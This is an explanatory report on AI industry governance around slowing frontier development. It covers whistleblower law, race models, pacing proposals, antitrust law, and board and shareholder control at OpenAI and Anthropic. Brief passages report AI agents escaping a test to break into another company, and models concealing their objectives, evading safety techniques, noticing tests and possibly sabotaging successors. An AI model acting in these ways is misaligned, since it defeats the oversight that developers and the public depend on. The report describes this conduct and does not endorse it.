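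California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is the main law covering staff warnings at AI companies. It bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The channel lowers the risk of speaking up, and the quarterly reports stop middle managers from keeping a concern to themselves.

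Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments left the law protecting fewer people than its supporters first intended. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who sees something alarming while making models more capable might not. The law also does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom an employee can safely report.

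Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares California's law with the federal proposal as Sayidali and colleagues described it in August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal proposal |
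|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | AI employees, and contractors too in the defence bill version |
| Danger they can report | Catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Status | In force | Before Congress in August 2026 |

If an engineer had realised before July that OpenAI's agents could escape from a test and break into another company, they might have lacked whistleblower protection under SB 53 because they would have had to show that this could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. Under the federal proposal, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger would have been enough. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblowers, favour the federal standard partly because courts have applied it for decades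 in cases about government employees. They think the proposal still has gaps.

Jacob Coxon used none of these channels and instead gave up his job to go straight to the public. Several senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill largely because of his resignation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Even with a good law, it is hard to establish why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that the employees who stay draw their own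 conclusions. Her case also shows that executives who raise concerns can face the same difficulties as engineers.

### Whether staff trust these channels

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier company staff whether they know about these channels and would use them. Public letters give a rough hint. Six of the thirteen people who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 (46 percent) withheld their names, compared with 24 percent of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". The share may have been higher in 2024 because that letter criticised the signatories' employers, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the later one. But thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison, and they don't include staff who were unwilling to sign at all.

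A company's own figures could understate how many employees have concerns. If its hotline receives two reports in a year, little may have gone wrong, or hardly anyone may have trusted the hotline. To find out which, a survey would have to ask employees whether they had ever seen something that worried them and kept quiet about it, as Milliken and her colleagues did in their interviews. Someone other than the employer would have to run the survey, since people who fear the hotline are unlikely to admit it on a company form.

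## How competition between companies shapes what leaders do

A chief executive can fear AI as much as any employee and still decide not to slow down, because the executive, unlike the employee, has to guess what rivals would do during a slowdown.

### Two companies and a slowdown

Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows a simple version with invented scores. Each leader scores the four outcomes based on both the company's success and the danger of a catastrophe, and higher is better. Company A's score comes first.

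| | Company B slows | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both leaders would rather both companies slow down (3 each) than both continue (1 each). But if B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. The same is true for B, so both continue.

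Greater fear can change this. Suppose both leaders come to think AI is so dangerous that even winning the race would be worse than a joint slowdown, and the score for continuing alone falls from 4 to 2. Each leader now does better by slowing if the other slows, but still does better by continuing if the other continues. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, A's average score is 3*q* for slowing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for continuing. Slowing is better only if *q* is above one half, so two badly frightened leaders will both continue if each gives the other a 40 percent chance of slowing.

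The frightened leader and the tempted one look the same to staff, because both keep training models. The frightened leader would slow down if given proof that B had slowed, but the tempted one would also need to face some penalty for continuing.

Real companies have more choices than the table allows. OpenAI partially paused in the summer and Anthropic delayed training for six weeks, both without waiting for their rivals, so companies seem able to withstand a short delay. Still, OpenAI disclosed that pausing its most capable models in September did real harm to its competitive position, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

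### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut safety to win a simplified race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

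A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

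s = μ / (en)

or at total safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
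|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the danger here. A lower *μ* also raises it, because skipping precautions then has more effect on who wins. When *μ* is high, though, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

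Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team can then see when cutting safety would benefit it. If every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 reduces safety to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

Every team in the model cuts safety even though it knows exactly how dangerous its own choice is. A leader who takes large risks may therefore understand them.

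The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified model in which teams race once, can't negotiate and face no regulator. The model assumes that precautions always slow the teams down, but in reality a safe AI system may be easier to sell. An enmity of 1 is extreme, since few executives would call a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model also doesn't separate a company's leaders from its staff, who might feel less enmity towards a rival where they have friends or former colleagues.

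Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Mergers would leave fewer people in control of the technology, which OpenAI considers a danger in itself. In their November 30 statement, Altman and Brockman say commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

### "Better us than them"

Many leaders justify continuing to compete by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise win, as Altman did in his 2015 message to Musk about Google.

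Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10 percent if their own company leads and 12 percent if a less careful rival does. By that estimate, taking the lead would cut the risk by a sixth. The executive can consistently believe that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that continuing to develop AI is a way to save lives.

The rival's leader may also think the world is safer with their own company in front, and the two can't both be right. If the leaders of five companies each believe that every rival would be more dangerous, at least four of them are wrong. More than one of them could be right only if they meant different things by "catastrophe", for instance if each counted a rival's rise to enormous power as one.

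Even a leader who is right that their company is safer than its rivals may be wrong to stay in the race, because the company could lose and its presence makes the others hurry. If the company has an even chance of winning, staying in lowers the average risk from 12 to 11 percent. But if the extra competition adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 13 percent, and the world would be safer if the company left.

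Amodei answers that a careful company also changes how its rivals behave. He calls this the Race to the Top, and says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If Anthropic's example reduced the risk from every company by three points, that would more than offset the two points added by the extra competition.

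Amodei is judging his own strategy here. Companies also probably copy cheap practices more readily than expensive ones. And he compares the risk with Anthropic to the risk without it. If a joint slowdown would bring the risk down to 5 percent, both 10 and 12 percent look bad, and a leader who believes these numbers should try hard to get an agreement to slow down. Amodei did call for one in September.

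### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The same reasoning appears in the companies' written rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

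Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger that a rival had already created. The February 2026 revision went further and dropped Anthropic's promise to pause.

A clause like OpenAI's is reasonable for one company, since safeguards on its own model do little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company adopted it, the most careless one could lower the standard for all. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and four companies were at 90 when a fifth released a model at 40, the requirement to stay ahead of the fifth would let the other four drop to 41. The condition about overall risk would then have to stop them, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

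These clauses are weak evidence of how dangerous executives think AI is, because an executive who expects a catastrophe and one who doesn't could both want the freedom to respond to a rival.

### Does competition change what leaders believe?

Competition limits what leaders do, and it may also bias what they believe through motivated reasoning, in which people accept an argument more easily because they want it to be true. A chief executive who has to compete every day will find it more comfortable to believe that the company's safeguards work than to doubt them.

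Staff would hear a leader constrained by competition admit the danger and complain about having no good way to avoid it. If competition has instead biased the leader's judgment, the leader would sincerely give a lower estimate of the danger than the evidence supports, and a better argument might not change their mind.

Leaders' statements about the danger mostly fit the idea that competition constrains them. According to Axios, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, yet he defends OpenAI's research strategy as the only way to keep up. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max airliner, and many people died as a result. Since Boeing had to know about the limitations to hide them, this older case also suggests that companies can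 cut corners knowingly.

Bias is more likely to affect narrower beliefs, such as how careful a rival is or how far behind China is. A leader can put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, which doesn't sound complacent, and still judge their own company too generously against others. The "better us than them" argument depends on a difference of only two points, so a small bias could reverse its conclusion. Coxon's complaint about "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic concerned beliefs of this kind.

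Several kinds of evidence could separate constraint from bias:

- **Blind ratings.** Researchers could remove the company names from several safety records and ask executives to rank them. If executives rank their own company first only when they can see its name, they are biased.
- **A change of position.** If a company falls from first to third and its leaders start to think the leading company should slow down, without any new technical evidence, competition has probably shaped their view.
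- **A credible agreement.** Once rivals have verifiably slowed, a constrained leader should slow too. A biased one may discover new reasons to continue.

Former employees offer weaker evidence. People who leave a company no longer need to justify working there, so if their risk estimates rise after they leave, they may have been biased before. But many leave because their estimates have already risen. Staff who stay are biased too, since their salaries and shares depend on the same race.

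### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down had become useful as well as necessary. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He wrote that studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

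His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that others can check whether they keep their promises. Amodei compared this to the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
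3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators address the trust problem in the payoff table by letting leaders see whether rivals have slowed, which gives them less reason to fear slowing themselves. Common limits address the temptation to race ahead while rivals slow. Amodei expected a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work without making them lose their commercial advantage or making the United States lose its lead.

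In November he went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally.

Musk replied on social media that Amodei was "right", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, which has the same title as the July petition. Musk did not have to give anything up to say this, and EconoTimes listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as having agreed to the first step.

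At a staff meeting reported on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, Altman had already discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In his public response, he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against letting a few organisations control AI, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

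OpenAI was short of computing power at the time, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so it could serve existing ones. A company that can't meet demand for its current model loses less by delaying the next one. Altman's support for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of how much he would give up, though he may still be sincere.

By October he was taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

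### Who would gain from a slowdown?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing its stock listing. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

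When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again raise the suspicion of regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* did so, and objected especially to restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

EconoTimes listed other possible benefits for the leading companies. A voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. It would also give companies time to recover what they have spent, and a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. The last suggestion fits poorly with figures OpenAI and Anthropic have since published, in which their models keep getting better at predicting text.

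A slowdown can extend or erase the leader's advantage, depending on its design. Suppose company B is three months behind company A. If a rule halves both companies' speed, B will need six months to reach A's current level, so A's lead in time doubles. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond A's current level until safety research catches up, B reaches that level in three months and A's lead disappears.

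Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress look more like the first rule, and he also wants to restrict exports of AI chips to China, which would hold followers back. So the suspicion is reasonable, but his sincerity doesn't settle it either way, because an executive who is honestly afraid of AI would still prefer the kind of slowdown that keeps their company ahead, and might not notice the preference.

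### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 22, Pachocki proposed the second kind of limit in OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of this kind.

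He expected further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). That is a perplexity of about 2, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure. He also expected current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested.

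Pachocki therefore wanted developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit to staying within the first limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. To start, he published OpenAI's own record. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

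Davidmanheim objected that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word. Suppose both companies' models have the same total prediction error on a passage, 104 units. If OpenAI's model splits the passage into 130 tokens and Anthropic's splits it into 160, their average errors per token are 0.8 and 0.65. A limit that bars averages below 0.7 would stop Anthropic and let OpenAI continue, though the two models predict the passage equally well. Measuring error per word on the same text would solve this, but OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, which outsiders can't use to check them.

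Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published the company's own curve. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It covers only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and science. A company that reached the limit could shift its effort to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable.

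In the race model, this exchange of data can either lower or raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, making everyone's capability public lowers the chance from 56 to 42 percent. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, it raises the chance from 33 to 42 percent. Companies that publish their progress may discover that a rival is uncomfortably close. But they also need to know roughly how far along everyone is to negotiate a limit, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder.

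### Antitrust law, Washington and Beijing

Even leaders who want an agreement may not be legally free to make one. Antitrust law restricts deals between competitors that reduce competition, and a promise not to release better products could look like such a deal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from clearly beneficial joint safety work. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, then warned that the law might prevent it.

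Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually. That is probably legally safer, because the legal risk comes mostly from agreements between companies. But it again makes it hard for companies to trust each other, because one that has promised its rivals nothing can drop the limits later.

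Antitrust law would also be a convenient excuse for a leader who didn't want to slow down. Companies can ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, so seriously seeking approval would be better evidence that a leader wants to slow down than publishing another essay.

The US government has so far resisted a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, which was unlikely to gain China's support for a slowdown.

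Bessent's objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a short one. If Chinese companies were eight months behind, American companies could together spend up to eight months on safety before losing the lead, though they would give up their margin for error. The two governments have also cooperated a little. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

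On September 3, nine days before Amodei's essay, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government. The five signatories were state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the framework to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties", and to last until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken capabilities progress.

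Bores and colleagues did not intend this to replace regulation. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their support makes it politically easier for a chief executive to start talks, but a statement by state legislators gives no protection from federal antitrust law. As of early December, no shared limit is known to be in force.

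## Shareholders, boards and employees who own stock

Directors, investors and employees, as well as rivals, limit what a worried chief executive can do. Directors can dismiss the executive, investors fund the next model, and many employees own shares that could lose value in a long delay.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves (the duty of loyalty). In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against the directors of the advertising website Craigslist, partly because they openly rejected the aim of increasing the company's value to shareholders.

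Directors still have a lot of freedom because, under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn decisions they made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal conflict of interest. A board could delay a dangerous model for six months and defend the delay as protection against lawsuits and lost customers. The law becomes a serious obstacle only if directors admit that the delay will cost shareholders more than it saves them.

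A public benefit corporation's directors have more discretion, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Suppose an AI accident would cause $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company responsible, which is worth $1 trillion. Delaying the model's release would cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point and cost the company $50 billion. On average, the delay would save the world as a whole $100 billion but save shareholders only $10 billion, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. A director should therefore release the model without delay unless they also count losses to people other than shareholders.

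The example overstates how reckless some shareholders are. A pension fund invested across the whole economy would bear part of the other $9 trillion, and human extinction would kill shareholders too.

Public benefit status lets directors put caution ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Delaware law protects directors when they balance profit against other interests, as long as their decision is informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person would approve. Members of the public can't sue over these decisions. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But they are more likely to complain about lost profit than about too little caution.

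### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it but can appoint and remove all its directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Those directors can dismiss Sam Altman. As a condition of the restructuring, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. That is much stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations.

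Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three dismissed researchers wrote to in October, can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its independence is harder to judge, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

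Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can elect and remove four of the seven directors. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

Directors elected by the Trust have not always held a majority in practice. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

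The Trust's power over releases is mostly indirect, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described it as able to block important company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) noted that Anthropic's filing denies the Trust authority over daily management and strategy. Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) reported that the board and the Trust must both approve it only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. To stop any other release against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

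Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubted that the trustees would act as a safety body. The four in office include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank, and he thought the Trust looked better suited to ordinary good governance. He also read the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. Employees receive a special class of share that has no financial value but lets them vote on a few such matters. If he is right, staff who trust Amodei more than the trustees could settle a dispute in Amodei's favour.

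Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. It spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Demis Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes that elect its board.

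| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who normally decides on a release | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's directors, whom the Foundation chooses | The chief executive or a designated substitute | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose seats the Trust fills | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and in some cases the Trust |
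| Google DeepMind | Google's leadership | Google and DeepMind executives | Alphabet's board |

### OpenAI, November 2023

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, and the board of a frontier company has used it once. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

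On paper the directors had complete control. They ran a nonprofit and owed their duty to its mission. OpenAI had told investors in its commercial arm that they might never see a profit. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

But Microsoft and the staff had other ways to apply pressure. Investors spent the weekend pushing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. OpenAI employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 signed, including Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and of the four who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo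 kept his seat.

The directors' motives for dismissing Altman remain in dispute. An independent review commissioned by OpenAI found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, caused the dismissal. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors who stop believing their chief executive can't judge whether the company is safe, even if they aren't afraid of any particular model.

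Employees had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Employees also risked fairly little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered to match their pay. Altman, by contrast, owned no direct stake in OpenAI.

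Employees also had reasons besides money to sign the letter. The directors had given only a vague sentence to explain why they removed a popular leader, so loyalty and confusion would have led many to sign. According to the letter, the directors had also told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". An employee who thought the world was safer with OpenAI had a sincere reason to disagree. And as more colleagues signed, refusing became conspicuous.

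People who signed could still be worried about AI. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, publicly called for the directors to resign. Six months later he left, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A breakdown of signatures by size of shareholding would help separate financial motives from others, but nobody has published one.

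The crisis is much better evidence about power than about beliefs. But it does show that a dispute over safety need not set executives against staff, since nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board, whose legal job was to restrain him.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed publicly for its stock listing on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The filing's risk factors section fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages. It runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the same section in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

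Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company's chief executive and most of its directors have to sign such a filing, so Anthropic's leaders can't easily claim later that they didn't know about their staff's fears.

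Anthropic also gave investors more specific warnings. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Capabilities might also advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test safety measures. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, in which case most of the loss would fall on people who own no Anthropic shares.

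Mills called these the wildest risk factors ever to appear in such a filing. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. They were judging the warnings by different standards, since the warnings are extreme compared with any other company's but mild compared with Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the chance of extinction. The warnings use the word "could", which a lawyer who thinks extinction almost impossible might approve as readily as Hubinger would.

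Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. He also understood the company's central business plan to be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it needs to keep up with its rivals. Amodei has called for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two are compatible if he thinks all companies should stop short of it together, but investors were buying shares in a company that would pursue it in the meantime.

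### Amodei's promise, and where the pressure comes from

On the first day of trading, Amodei said Anthropic would not let commercial or political pressure set the pace of its work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). He compared the industry's new speed to a car that could suddenly do 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and told CNBC that Anthropic would "only drive at 90" and use the rest to build its models properly. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quoted him calling the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

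Eleven days later, he revealed a six-week training delay that did not depend on rivals, so it goes a little further than Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

Public shareholders can do little to make Amodei break his promise. However many shares they own, they have at most 49.9 percent of the votes, and the company told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. But their votes could matter in an argument about slowing down. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' special vote follows the split among ordinary shares if a majority of the founders can't agree how to cast it. The special share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, only about a third of the directors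 would come up for election each year, making it hard for angry investors to take over quickly.

Anthropic's contracts create stronger pressure. It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, and some agreements require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. Missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others.

Sharma suggested that boards should ask for the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic could easily afford one. It reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. If a delay lost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion, or less than 3 percent of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz found in the filing. A two-year delay would be much harder to afford, because customers could leave for a better model while Anthropic kept paying for computing. Shareholders could also hurt the company over a delay that long,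 even without a vote.

### Employees who are also shareholders

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in stock, so engineers face a conflict between profit and caution themselves, as well as with the board. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. *Anthropic files for IPO*, in Tom's Hardware, noted that Anthropic's listing gives its employees a way to sell too.

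An engineer with 20,000 Anthropic shares would have $1.66 million in stock at the offer price of $83. If a long delay pushed the price down by 10 percent, the engineer would lose $166,000.

Even a completely selfish engineer might accept that loss. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. By that standard, cutting a person's own chance of dying by one percentage point is worth about $130,000. If the delay reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, this engineer would be slightly worse off, but a colleague with half as many shares would lose $83,000 and be better off.

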